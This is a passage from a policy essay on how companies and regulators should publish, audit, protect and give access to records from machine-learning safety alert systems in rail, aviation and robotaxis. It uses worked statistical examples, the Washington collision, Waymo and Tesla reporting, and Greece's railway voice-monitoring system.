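Records have some uses even if nobody has to respond to them. Investigators can use them to reconstruct an accident quickly, as AITAT is trying to do for Urda, and to test a company's claims, such as the claim that Cuenca was an isolated case, against its own history. A conscientious manager can use them to find problems early. But records alone do not make anyone slow a train or move a helicopter route, and a company may have an incentive to keep as few as possible if their main use is to prove, after an accident,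 that it knew of the danger.

In guidance dated 13 November 2026, Spain's rail safety agency asks infrastructure managers to have a second person check critical orders, such as letting a train pass a stop signal, and to keep an auditable record of each check. The record is to include who supervised the order, its details and the time. The managers have six months to send the agency an action plan with deadlines and staffing needs, according to El Español's *Seguridad Ferroviaria impulsa la doble validación en el control del tráfico* (2026).

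A deadline for a plan is better than a recommendation with no end date, but the check itself is the weak point. In the 98 conversations, drivers and controllers routinely skipped a safeguard that was already compulsory, so a second signature could also become a habit. The agency could guard against this by comparing some of the records with the voice recordings each month, and by planting a few wrong orders in training exercises to see whether the second person notices.

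A transparency standard should attach at least four things to the record: a limit that triggers a response, a named person who must respond, a deadline, and a written answer that gives reasons for any refusal. For Washington, the limit might have been one very close encounter a month. The FAA would then have had to explain, more than once a year, why it was leaving the helicopter route unchanged. It might have had good reasons, but it would have had to state them while others could still challenge them.

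The same rule needs to cover recommendations that a company accepts but does not finish carrying out. An accepted recommendation that is still unfinished after 12 months could count as a refusal, and the company would have to publish its reasons. The Cuenca report is dated 26 June 2025, so if the review of restart orders was still unfinished a year later, Adif would have had to defend the delay in public four months before the collision at Urda.

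## Publishing the figures and checking them

A limit that triggers a response works only if the company calculates the figure the same way every time and lets someone else check it. A quarterly or yearly report should contain at least seven figures. The table shows them for the invented railway with a million train movements, 500 hazards and 10,000 alerts. The counts of near misses, suppressed alerts and outage hours are extra assumptions.

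| Figure | Formula | Invented railway | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alerts per movement** | alerts ÷ movements | 10 per 1,000 | 9.8 to 10.2 |
| **Precision** | alerts that pointed to a real hazard ÷ all alerts | 450 ÷ 10,000 = 4.5% | 4.1% to 4.9% |
| **Miss rate** | hazards without an alert ÷ all hazards | 50 ÷ 500 = 10% | 8% to 13% |
| **Response rate to true alerts** | true alerts heeded ÷ all true alerts | 414 ÷ 450 = 92% | 89% to 94% |
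| **Near misses per movement** | near misses ÷ movements | 60 per million | 46 to 77 |
| **Suppressed alerts** | alerts an inhibit rule blocked ÷ alerts given or blocked | 400 ÷ 10,400 = 3.8% | 3.5% to 4.2% |
| **Hours out of service** | hours the system was off or faulty ÷ hours trains ran | 8,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.8% | Give the longest outage instead |

The 95% range shows how far chance alone could have moved the figure, but it does not cover mistakes in the data. The range for the miss rate, for example, assumes that the company knows about all 50 missed hazards.

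The report should print both counts behind each rate so readers can check the arithmetic. The NTSB counted 85 very close encounters in 944,179 airline movements near Washington and gave the share as 0.004%, but those counts give 0.009%. It also reported an average of 65.6 encounters a month within 1,000 feet, based on 4,067 encounters between January 2018 and February 2025. Over those 86 months, the average would be 47. To get 65.6, the analysts would have had to divide by 62 months, so they probably left out two years.

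Each figure should also be labelled with the software version. Suppose model M-19 missed 32 of 400 hazards (8%), and its successor, M-20, missed 18 of 100 (18%). The combined miss rate would be 10%, and readers couldn't tell from it that the update had probably made the detector worse.

Leaving out suppressed alerts can make a dangerous place look ordinary. Between February 2020 and February 2025, flights near Reagan National Airport received 13.9 resolution advisories (collision avoidance commands) per 10,000 flights, against a national average of 21.7, and the airport ranked 114th of 257. But the collision avoidance system does not issue these commands at the low heights where the helicopter route met the runway approach, so the rate could not reflect the danger there. The system issues traffic advisories down to lower heights, but only about 42% of flights recorded them.

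Another figure is the share of missed hazards that lead to harm. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026), a theoretical paper, separates the chance that a system fails from the chance that its failure leads to harm. On the invented railway, 11 of the 50 missed hazards (22%) led to an incident. The company could reduce that share without improving the detector, for instance by lowering speeds in fog. The paper's formula assumes that only system failures lead to harm, but 13 of the railway's 24 incidents followed a correct alert. The company would leave out those 13 if it published only the rate of system failure and the rate of harm after failure.

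### What a random sample can miss

The miss rate is the hardest of these figures to establish. The railway's 990,000 movements without an alert include the 50 missed hazards, but a real company would not know which movements those were. If it reviewed a random sample of 10,000, the sample would contain about 0.5 missed hazards on average, and there would be a 60% chance that it contained none.

Finding none proves less than it seems to. If a share *p* of silent movements contains a missed hazard, the chance that *n* random movements contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with an empty sample is the one that would produce an empty sample 5% of the time:

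(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n* when *p* is small

This is the rule of three, the same 3/*n* limit that applied earlier to conflict alerts. For 10,000 movements, *p* could be as high as 0.0003, which is about 300 missed hazards among the 990,000. The miss rate could then be as high as 300 ÷ 750, or 40%, so the company could say only that its detector misses between 0% and 40% of hazards.

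A bigger random sample is impractical because the company would have to review 198,000 movements to expect to find ten missed hazards. If each movement takes an hour to watch, the reviews would take about 120 full-time staff a year.

### Looking where misses are likely

The company can learn much more by concentrating on silent movements where the detector's score came close to the threshold, and on those where the train passed an independent sensor, such as a laser scanner beside the track. The scanner checks every passing movement automatically, so people need to look only at the cases where it reported an object. The table shows an invented result.

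| Silent movements | Total | Reviewed by people | Misses found | Weight | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Score of 0.50 or more** | 5,000 | 2,500 | 15 | 2 | 30 |
| **Passed a scanner** | 100,000 | 1,500, all those where the scanner reported an object | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **All others** | 885,000 | 6,000 | 0 | 147.5 | 0 |

The weight is the number of movements that each checked movement represents. Reviewers looked at half of the near-threshold movements, so each miss they found there counts twice. The scanner checked its whole group, so each miss in that group counts once. Ignoring the weights would seriously distort the estimate, because 17 misses in 10,000 reviewed movements would suggest almost 1,700 in the year.

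The weighted total is 32, but the zero for the remaining movements is weak evidence. By the rule of three, there could still be up to about 440 misses among them. The scanner data give a better estimate. If hazards are as common elsewhere as they are beside the scanners, the 2 misses found in 100,000 scanned movements imply about 18 among the other 885,000, for a total of 50. Because that estimate is based on only two misses, the 18 could be anywhere from 2 to 64. It would be too high if companies put scanners at known danger spots, as they tend to, and too low if the scanners failed to detect some hazards. The report should publish the 32 and the 50 separately, with the assumption behind each.

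Reviewing the 4,000 short clips from the first two groups would take about 330 hours at five minutes each. The 6,000 full recordings from the remaining movements would take 6,000 hours to review, and reviewers found nothing in them. The company could reasonably review only 1,000 of these recordings and buy another scanner. It should still review some, because only these recordings can reveal a kind of hazard that neither the detector nor the scanner recognises.

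For the silent movements, the company would then keep:

- a one-line entry for all 990,000
- a clip of every near-threshold case and every case where the scanner reported an object, 6,500 in all, or about 160 gigabytes
- the full video of 1,000 movements, or about 2,250 gigabytes

Software should pick the 1,000 at random before the trains set off, so that nobody can choose them by how they turned out.

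### How long to keep the records

The EU's six-month minimum for keeping AI logs is long enough for common events but not for rare ones. A company needs logs covering about three times the average gap between events to have a 95% chance of recording at least one, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three.

| The event happens on average | Chance that six months of records contain one | Time needed for a 95% chance |
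|---|---|---|
| **Once a month** | 99.8% | 3 months |
| **Once a year** | 39% | 3 years |
| **Once every four years** | 12% | 12 years |

Six months is also too short to judge whether an update helped. If the railway misses 25 hazards in one half-year and 15 in the next, the drop could easily be due to chance, or it could be seasonal.

A team at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory examined 366 resolution advisories recorded within ten nautical miles of Reagan National and could confidently identify the other aircraft in only 123, of which 56 involved helicopters. Helicopter operators were largely unaware that they had been involved in such events, and one changed its procedures when it found out. In a letter of 17 February, the NTSB (2026) asked the FAA to notify those involved while the relevant data still exist.

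A reasonable rule would be to keep one-line entries and written alert records for ten years, which takes only a few gigabytes, and video clips for three years. Records of near misses and missed hazards should be kept for as long as the system is in use.

### What counts as a close encounter

Near misses need a definition before anyone can count them. The FAA's *ENR 1.14 Air Traffic Incidents* defines a near midair collision as an incident in which aircraft come within 500 feet of each other and could have collided. A crew member's report that a collision hazard existed also counts. Other US systems use different criteria, and their totals for the Washington area differ greatly.

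| Source | What it counts | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public near-midair database** | Reported near midair collisions | 1987 to March 2021 | 0.9 |
| **Controllers' mandatory reports** | Close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes | March 2013 to March 2024 | 8 |
| **FAA data-sharing programme** | Airliner and helicopter within 600 feet horizontally and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 65 |
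| **FAA performance data** | Aeroplane within 500 feet of a helicopter on either of two routes | January 2018 to February 2025 | 67 |
| **FAA risk tool** | Encounters flagged as potentially risky, of any aircraft type | June 2022 to May 2025 | 291 |

The risk tool is the Aviation Risk Identification and Assessment system, or ARIA. It scans radar data for aircraft less than 8.33 nautical miles apart and calculates an index from their distance, projected closest approach and closing speed. Human reviewers then examine encounters that pass a threshold. MITRE, the research organisation that developed ARIA with the FAA, says it puts the rare high-risk events "at the top of the pile".

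Between June 2022 and May 2025, ARIA flagged 874 encounters in the Washington area, and the reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. Broderick writes in *FAA Data Did Not Flag Midair Collision Risks Before DCA Accident* that these three years came before the collision, but the period given by the NTSB ends four months after it.

According to the headline, the data were at fault, but the tool did flag encounters. The reviews were subjective and mostly concerned with whether anyone had broken a rule. An FAA manager acknowledged that reviewers might disagree about what counted as a possible collision. Reviewers also did not normally check pilots' and controllers' voluntary reports of close calls. At the rate in the performance data, about 200 encounters within 500 feet would have occurred over those three years. Some were probably safe crossings, but it is hard to believe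 all of them were.

The rule of three is unreliable here because it assumes that reviewers will recognise a hit when they see one, and these reviewers were looking for something else. Applied to 874 cases with no hits, the rule would put the true number of near midair collisions at three or fewer, which could be too low.

The NTSB has asked the FAA to create an objective definition of a close encounter and a public database of such events. The definition could combine distance with time to closest approach. Publishing counts at several distances, such as 1,500, 1,000 and 500 feet, would avoid an argument over which one is right and would make the figures harder to manipulate by changing the limit.

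### How a report can mislead

The invented railway could make its results look better without making a single train safer.

| Change | Effect on the figures | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| **A higher alert threshold** | Alerts fall to 6,000 and precision rises from 4.5% to 7%, but missed hazards rise from 50 to 80 | Alerts per movement drop on the day of the change, which the threshold log records |
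| **A new definition of near miss** | Counting only trains that stop within 25 metres of an obstacle, instead of 50, halves near misses from 60 to 30 | Last year's near misses also halve under the new definition |
| **Alerts reclassified as nuisance** | Removing 5,000 alerts from the total doubles precision to 9% | The published alerts no longer match the number in the log |
| **Missing hours** | Dropping ten hazards that the system missed during outages cuts the miss rate from 10% to 8% | Health entries cover fewer hours than the trains ran |
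| **A convenient denominator** | "No missed hazard on 99.995% of movements" replaces "10% of hazards missed" | The report gives a percentage without the counts behind it |

Some of these changes may be sensible. A company with too many false alerts may be right to raise the threshold, as long as it discloses the change and publishes the number of extra misses. It should publish old and new figures side by side for at least a year after any change of method.

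Figures can also improve because people stop reporting. A former quality control specialist at the Washington tower told the NTSB that aircraft often came closer together than the rules allowed, that these events largely went unreported, and that managers often discouraged reports because they made the tower "look bad". The FAA also stopped adding to the public near-midair database in 2021 during a software change, so a search for the years just before the collision would find nothing.

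*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a raw count can't separate such effects because it combines people's willingness to report, how widely a system is used, and how often each use causes harm. Trends are more reliable if the bias stays the same, so an unannounced change of method makes them much less reliable. The paper also recommends giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. A company in that position should print "not known" and the number of cases it checked.

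### What robotaxi companies publish

Robotaxis are driverless taxis that rely on machine learning. They normally have no driver to alert, so their published data contain little about operator responses. Robotaxis are still a useful test of how companies report safety.

Waymo, the largest US operator, reports driving 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It gives a rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, and includes 95% confidence intervals for its rates. Anyone can repeat the calculation by downloading the mileage and a list of crashes with their federal report numbers.

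Waymo also publishes a log of its corrections and changes of method. In June 2025 the US Standing General Order stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes. Waymo (2025) explains in its release notes that the new rule covers some kinds of minor crash more fully than others. The company dropped its comparison with human drivers for crashes of any severity, rather than present the fall in reports as progress. It also discloses in the log that an earlier file wrongly marked eight injury crashes as having no injury.

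Waymo chooses the human benchmark, which includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a better result does not prove that its cars are safer than a careful driver. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be large, at about 74% instead of 82%.

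City figures need more care. The site shows 100% fewer serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where the cars have had none in 8.6 million miles. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 0.35 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22. An average human driver would also have had none over that distance about 15% of the time. The evidence is much stronger in Los Angeles, where the cars have had none in 67 million miles and the highest plausible rate is 0.045, against a human rate of 0.15.

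Waymo's downloads cover crashes and mileage but not near misses. Its comparison with human drivers also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the robotaxi, even if the robotaxi may have contributed. For example, it would not count a crash in which a robotaxi made another car swerve into a wall. Waymo leaves these crashes out to match police data, which also omit vehicles that nothing touched.

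Tesla's robotaxi reports have lacked the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. The service started in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and human safety monitors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Electrek's *Tesla reports another 'Robotaxi' crash, still only has a single unsupervised car* (2026) notes that the next monthly filing added one crash, down from five, but that nobody can tell whether the fleet became safer without the mileage.

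Tesla also withheld every crash description as confidential and later released all 17. In Electrek's reading, most of the crashes were not the system's fault, so Tesla had withheld information in its own favor. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that remote human operators were driving in at least two of the crashes, a fact Tesla had also withheld. Counting crashes per system therefore requires a record of who or what was in control in each one.

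### An audit in four steps

An auditor should first check whether the list of cases is complete, because missing cases cannot be found by sampling an incomplete list.

The auditor reconciles the counts, starting from a record that the alerting system did not produce, such as the signalling system's log of train movements. For example, that log might list 1,000,000 movements and the detector's log 985,000. If the company reported 8,000 hours out of service and each movement lasts an hour, 7,000 movements are unexplained. The eight cases must also add up to the total, and the incidents should match police and insurance records. The auditor also checks filing dates, because a company that files late can make its most recent figures look better than they are. In a letter of 10 October 2025, the NHTSA (2025) told Tesla that it had opened an inquiry after finding numerous crash reports submitted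 several months or more after the crashes.

*Auditors should trace a sample between the published figures and the raw data in both directions.* Checking published cases against the video and sensor data will show whether the company classified them correctly, and looking for cases from the raw recordings in the published totals will show whether it left any out. If 300 randomly chosen entries contain no error, the error rate is probably below 1%. The regulator should pick the sample after the company has submitted its digital fingerprints, when it is too late to alter the records.

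People who work with raw recordings may know of events missing from the published figures. Senator Markey's office (2026) wrote to the US road safety regulator in June about "serious statistical problems" in Tesla's data. The letter describes former Tesla staff who labelled videos from cars with the company's driver assistance system and said they repeatedly saw dangerous events, including cars nearly striking children. An auditor could test these allegations by counting such events in a random sample of the same videos.

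An auditor should test the detector by placing dummies beside the track, without announcing the places or times, and should include bad weather. If the detector finds all 60 dummies, its miss rate in those conditions is probably below 5%. The auditor should also test the human reviewers, for example by mixing 20 clips of known missed hazards into their work. If they spot 16, they catch about 80%, so an estimate of 32 missed hazards should rise to 40. A similar test of the FAA's reviewers might have shown well before the collision that they were not looking for near midair collisions.

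The auditor runs a random selection of stored recordings through the archived software and checks that the same alerts appear. Running them again with last year's threshold shows how much of any improvement came from the model and how much from a change of settings. For example, if precision rose from 4.5% to 7% but the new model scores only 4.6% at the old threshold, nearly all of the gain came from changing the threshold.

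The audit report should list every discrepancy, including those the company has since corrected, and state who chose and paid the auditor. The NTSB asked the US transport department's inspector general to audit safety management and data sharing at the FAA's air traffic organisation and to make the results public. The Air Current reports that the department and the inspector general agreed to audit the organisation's safety culture. That audit could address the pressure not to file reports, but someone would still have to compare the published counts with the radar data.

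## Who may see the records and how they may be used

An auditor, manager, prosecutor or journalist who traces published figures back to the recordings will also learn which driver ignored which alert. Staff who expect punishment have an incentive to report less and to pick the reason code least likely to be held against them. A transparency standard therefore has to specify who may see each part of the record and what they may do with it.

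### Seven levels of access

| Who | What they need | Proposed default | Main reason against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Operator concerned** | Their own alerts and responses, and how reviewers labelled them | Full access within a week, with the right to add comments. After an incident, investigators interview them first | Operators may fit later explanations to the recording |
| **Operating company** | Every case, to repair the system and improve training | The safety team sees names. Line managers see totals unless a review panel refers a case to them | Managers can't help a struggling driver they can't identify |
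| **Other companies exposed to the same hazard** | What happened, where, and with which equipment and software version | A summary without names within 30 days, or at once if the danger continues | Rivals learn a company's weaknesses, and the time and place may identify the crew |
| **Regulator** | Figures, definitions and enough raw data to check them | Quarterly figures, and random samples without names | Inspectors can't follow an operator who moves between companies |
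| **Accident investigator** | Everything, unedited | Immediate access, including decryption keys and archived software | Staff may talk less freely if the evidence later reaches prosecutors |
| **Courts** | The facts of one case | Automatic data by court order. Volunteered explanations only if a judge finds that the need outweighs the harm to future reporting | Injured people may lose evidence |
| **Public** | Whether the system works and is improving | The seven published figures with their counts, and anonymous summaries of serious cases | Readers may misread the figures, and vandals may learn what a detector misses |

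The courts' row has different rules for automatic data and volunteered explanations because drivers can withhold explanations. In the sample record of a driver's response, the system logged the horn and the brake automatically, but the reason code, "already acting", exists only because the driver entered it. If prosecutors could use reason codes, drivers would soon choose them to protect themselves legally. The driver should still be free to release the code, since it may be the only evidence in his favour, but the company should not be able to release it for him.

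Companies will dislike hiding names from line managers, with some reason. If one driver accounts for 12 of the invented railway's 36 unheeded true alerts, somebody has to deal with it. The safety team can arrange training or a medical check, but it should first compare that driver with others on the same line, who may get as many false alerts and ignore as many true ones.

There is some evidence that publicity improves safety. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) notes that injuries at US mines fell after mine owners had to put their safety records in their financial reports. Those records were already public elsewhere, so prominence seems to matter as well as access. Voluntary disclosure is a poor substitute for required disclosure, as the same paper found that companies involved in AI incidents reported fewer than 2% of them.

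### Just culture

Under the just culture principle, organisations punish gross negligence and deliberate violations but not honest mistakes. EU Regulation 376/2014, the law on aviation occurrence reports, protects people whose actions are "commensurate with their experience and training", but not in cases of gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

Most unheeded alerts clearly qualify for protection. A controller who misses an alert while handling 12 aircraft has made an honest mistake, as has a driver who dismisses a true alert after 20 false ones, but a driver who tapes over the loudspeaker has not. A driver who acknowledges every alarm from habit without looking falls somewhere in between. Safety specialists often use a substitution test, asking whether a colleague with the same training might have done the same in the same conditions. If half the drivers at a depot silence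 the alarm from habit, punishing one of them won't change much.

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues that who draws the line between acceptable and culpable conduct matters more than where they draw it. An employer has an interest in blaming the driver instead of the detector it bought. A panel with a staff representative, a safety specialist and an outsider is a better choice, and it should judge the driver's response to the alert before learning the outcome.

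### What aviation law protects

| Protection | What it shields | When the shield falls |
|---|---|---|
| **ICAO Annex 19** (international standard) | Voluntary reports. States are encouraged to protect mandatory reports too | Apparent gross negligence, wilful misconduct or crime, or a finding that justice or safety needs the data more than future reporting does |
| **EU Regulation 376/2014** | Reporters and people named in reports, against punishment by employers or the state | Wilful misconduct, or a severe disregard of an obvious risk. National criminal law still applies |
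| **EU flight data monitoring** | Flight crews, because the programme must be non-punitive | Depends on each airline's procedure |
| **US Aviation Safety Reporting System** | People who promptly report an inadvertent violation, against FAA penalties | Crime, accident, deliberate violation, or an earlier violation in the past five years |
| **US Aviation Safety Action Program**, and a similar programme for controllers | Employees' reports, which a joint committee reviews | Intentional disregard for safety, crime, drugs or alcohol, or false reports |
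| **US Flight Operational Quality Assurance** | Airlines' flight data, against FAA enforcement | Criminal or deliberate acts |

Suppose a pilot reports that he did not follow a terrain warning because he could see the runway. Under the EU regulation, his airline cannot discipline him on the basis of the report. This protection covers only the information in the report, so the police can still investigate the flight if they receive a passenger's video of it.

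Alert logs are recorded automatically, so rules that protect only reports would leave most of their contents exposed. The flight data programmes are the closer model because they cover data that the aircraft records whether or not the pilot files a report.

The protection is weakest in court. In 2019 Switzerland's highest court upheld an air traffic controller's conviction over a 2013 near miss in which nobody was hurt. US federal judges have disagreed about whether people suing an airline can get its staff's safety reports. One recognised a limited privilege for the reports after a 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, and another refused it after a 2006 crash in Lexington, Kentucky.

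Legal protection can have a large effect on reporting. Denmark changed its law in 2001 to keep reports by aviation staff confidential and protect those who file them from punishment. According to a 2004 guide by the Global Aviation Information Network, an industry group, Danish air traffic control received about 980 reports in the following year, up from 15. The increase does not by itself show that flying became safer, but similar events had presumably been going unreported before the change.

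### Fear and missing access near Washington

The NTSB found much worse conditions in the FAA's Air Traffic Organization, which runs US air traffic control. In a presentation to the board, Price said that managers there did not foster a positive safety culture and that staff feared retaliation for raising safety issues. Price also reported low morale at the Washington tower after a downgrade that managers did not explain openly. The presentation does not estimate how many reports the fear suppressed.

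Some facts come out only when people feel free to talk. An Army instructor pilot told investigators after the accident that he sometimes answered a controller's traffic warning before he had seen the other aircraft, if he knew it was far away. Homendy notes that this broke FAA requirements and that the instructor on the accident helicopter had probably developed the same habit. Radar data can't reveal the habit, and a voice recording contains only a pilot saying he has the traffic in sight. A protected report before January 2025 might have alerted the FAA to the habit, which its records of thousands of close encounters did not show.

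The helicopter operators near Washington did not know about their collision-avoidance events because the airlines and the FAA held the data. FAA safety management rules require companies to share information about hazards with others, but according to Price's presentation, the FAA's guidance for its own air traffic organisation does not.

If an analyst removes the time and flight number from a record to keep the airline's pilots anonymous, nobody can work out which helicopter to warn. The helicopter's operator needs the time, place, heights and alert type, but not the pilots' names. In a small helicopter unit, the time alone will identify the crew, so the unit should have to accept the same ban on punishment before it receives the data.

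### The Tempe prosecution

The best-known criminal case against a person supervising an automated vehicle arose from a crash in Tempe, Arizona. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The car used machine learning to recognise objects, and a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel. The case has ended, and Uber sold the unit responsible for the car in 2020.

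*Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison* (Appicharla, 2026) reproduces the NTSB's account. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her correctly. Uber had designed it not to brake in an emergency, relying on the driver to step in. The inward-facing camera showed Vasquez looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact. The car sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before the collision, which left no time to respond.

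In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers said she had been checking a work messaging app, while police said she had been streaming a television show.

A just culture rule might not have protected Vasquez, since watching a show while supervising a test car could count as gross negligence. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and too little protection against complacency. A camera recorded Vasquez's face, but there was no comparable record of the managers' decisions. A standard should require a log of who approved each threshold, inhibit rule and staffing cut, so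 that the evidence covers managers as well as the operator.

### Rail, road and shipping

Rail could copy the aviation model with few changes, because drivers and signallers are trained professionals with an employer and a safety regulator. The EU's rail safety directive requires companies to promote "a culture of mutual trust, confidence and learning" while ensuring confidentiality. Unlike the aviation regulation, it does not ban punishment. CESI, a European trade union confederation, and its train drivers' unions have lobbied the European Commission and the EU's rail agency for just culture in rail, citing good experience in air traffic management. In the United States, railroad staff can report close calls confidentially through a system run by NASA if their railroad has chosen to join.

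Lorry and bus fleets could use the same model as rail. It suits private motorists poorly, because they don't need protection from an employer and don't file reports that they might withhold out of fear. Privacy law suits them better. Under US federal law, the data in a car's event recorder belongs to the owner or lessee, though a court can order its release.

Legal protection for crews is hardest to guarantee in shipping. A ship may fly one country's flag, employ officers from a second and run aground in a third, and the flag state's promise not to prosecute does not bind the coastal state. Shipping companies can protect their crews from internal discipline, but dependable legal protection would require an international agreement.

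Unions distinguish between recording for safety and recording for discipline, but a promise about purpose does not always persuade them. In Slovakia, the government decided to put cameras in train cabs after two accidents in late 2025. TASR's *Train Drivers Submit Petition against In-cab Cameras to Transport Ministry* quotes an official guarantee that nobody would use them to spy on drivers. The drivers replied that existing equipment already records speed, braking and radio calls. They also cited an opinion from a Czech transport research centre that did not recommend the cameras, according to TASR's *Train Drivers Federation Protests against Body Cameras*. The state railway still plans to buy 430 body cameras.

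Australia's rail union also opposes in-cab recording, but its national secretary told Rail Express (*Concerns raised over in cab surveillance proposal*) that it would accept recorders under strict conditions. A written limit on use, with penalties for breaking it, gives a union terms it can agree to.

### Greece's system for checking conversations

In February 2023 two trains collided head-on at Tempi in Greece, killing 57 people. Recordings of careless talk between railway staff caused public anger. In May 2026 then deputy transport minister Konstantinos Kyranakis introduced a system that uses machine learning to transcribe radio calls between stationmasters and drivers and flag departures from procedure. It links each conversation to a specific train service and employee, according to To Vima's *Αυτή είναι η εφαρμογή που «θωρακίζει» τα τρένα* (2026).

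Kyranakis told Skai (*Κυρανάκης στον ΣΚΑΪ*) that the control centre can step in immediately, instead of learning about the problem in an accident inquiry. This is an advantage because a flag on a wrong restart order, like the one at Urda, would be useful if it reached someone while the train was still moving.

A person listens to the original recording before anyone decides that an employee broke the rules. According to the government's account in newmoney's *Τι αλλάζει στην ασφάλεια του σιδηροδρόμου και στον έλεγχο των τρένων*, the system had analysed more than 120,000 conversations by November, with very few findings. Staff may have become more careful because they know the system analyses their conversations. But Spanish investigators found routine rule-breaking in just 98 conversations, so the Greek software may also be missing violations. Reviewers could check by listening to 300 unflagged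 conversations. Even if they found no violations, up to 1% of conversations, or about 1,200, could still contain them.

A separate part of the platform warns the control centre when two trains are on course to collide, a task that does not require machine learning. It records the alert, the calls, the reaction time and who was responsible for each action, according to Dnews' *Σιδηρόδρομος*. Few other railways are known to keep such a complete record. The difficulty is how managers may use it. Proto Thema's *Kyranakis on the modernization of the railways* (2025), which covered the minister's announcement of the law, reported that penalties for breaking the rules range from retraining to dismissal.

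In May 2025 Kyranakis encouraged staff to report safety problems without fear. In February 2026 he said that nobody would talk about food on the radio again and that employees who did not comply would face dismissal, according to Flash's *Κυρανάκης*. Chatter can distract, but failing to confirm an order is far more dangerous. Staff who fear the system could also move their conversations to private phones, where it could detect neither problem.

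The drivers' side already describes a climate of fear. The train company Hellenic Train dismissed Kostas Genidounias, a former union president who had warned about safety gaps before Tempi, the day after he announced his return to union politics. The notice gave no reason, and he told Efsyn (*«Τους ενόχλησε η επιστροφή μου στον συνδικαλισμό»*) that the aim was to intimidate. He later told HuffPost that about ten drivers had been punished in eight months without independent findings. These claims come from one side and do not concern the voice system, but they will affect whether staff trust it.

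Privacy regulators would not accept employees' consent as a justification for this monitoring. They treat such consent as invalid because the employer has too much power over the employee, according to a trade union researcher quoted in in.gr's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στην εργασία* (2026). In 2019 the Hellenic Data Protection Authority fined a PricewaterhouseCoopers company €150,000 for processing staff data unlawfully and shifting the burden of compliance onto the employees (*Ενημερωτικό Δελτίο*, 2019). The railway therefore needs another legal basis, such as a legal duty, and must show that the monitoring is necessary and proportionate.

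The EU AI Act also lists systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour as high-risk. From December 2027, employers must inform staff and their representatives before using such a system. The exemption for systems already in use may let the Greek railway keep running its present version without meeting these duties.

A better default would be to send each flag straight to the control centre so that staff can correct the order, then to the safety team, and to managers only if a panel finds gross negligence. The railway should also publish how many flags it received, how many the reviewers upheld and how many led to a penalty. Employees should be able to hear the recording and challenge the transcript, since speech recognition can get a station name wrong over a noisy radio.

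### Trade secrets

Manufacturers have legitimate reasons to keep some information secret, since a rival could copy a trained model or learn from a list of its weaknesses. In 2022 Waymo sued California's motor vehicle department to keep parts of its permit documents secret, such as how its cars handle emergencies, and a judge ruled in its favour. Waymo argued that disclosure would discourage companies from sharing information with regulators, and pilots make much the same argument about their reports.

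Suppliers have a weaker case for keeping alert records confidential, because nobody can rebuild a detector from the time of an alert, the software version number and whether the driver braked. A standard should list those fields, along with the outcome, as never confidential. Suppliers could keep the model, its training data and its exact thresholds from the public, but not from the regulator or accident investigators. They should still have to publish the date of each threshold change and its effect on false alerts and missed hazards.

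### Records in lawsuits

Company lawyers worry that a record of ignored alerts will prove the company knew about a danger. Missing records can also hurt a company, as a 2025 verdict against Tesla shows. In April 2019, a Tesla using Autopilot, which relies on machine learning to interpret camera images, ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it.

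The plaintiffs asked Tesla for the data the car had recorded around the crash, and Tesla said it could not find it. The plaintiffs' expert then recovered evidence from the car's computer that the car had sent the data to Tesla within minutes of the crash. Tesla eventually located its copy and told the court that it had made mistakes but had not hidden anything on purpose. It blamed the crash on the driver, who was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. It also said that no car, then or now, would have prevented the crash.

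In August 2025 the jury found Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla called the verdict wrong and said it would appeal. Juries do not explain their awards, so nobody can say how much the missing data affected this one.

Without the raw data, the plaintiffs would have had a much weaker case, so a standard that kept alert logs out of court would be unfair to injured people. Protecting the company's own analysis of its alerts is easier to justify, and US law has precedents. People who sue a railroad for damages cannot use the accident reports it files with the federal regulator. A similar rule protects data that road authorities compile to identify dangerous places, including level crossings.

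Whether a company's analysis is protected from use in court should depend on what the company does with it. If the hypothetical railway counts its 36 unheeded true alerts and responds to the finding by the deadline, a court should get the logs but not the analysis. If it misses the deadline or deletes the logs, the court should get whatever remains of both. The standard has to make the counting compulsory, because a cautious lawyer might otherwise advise the railway never to do it.
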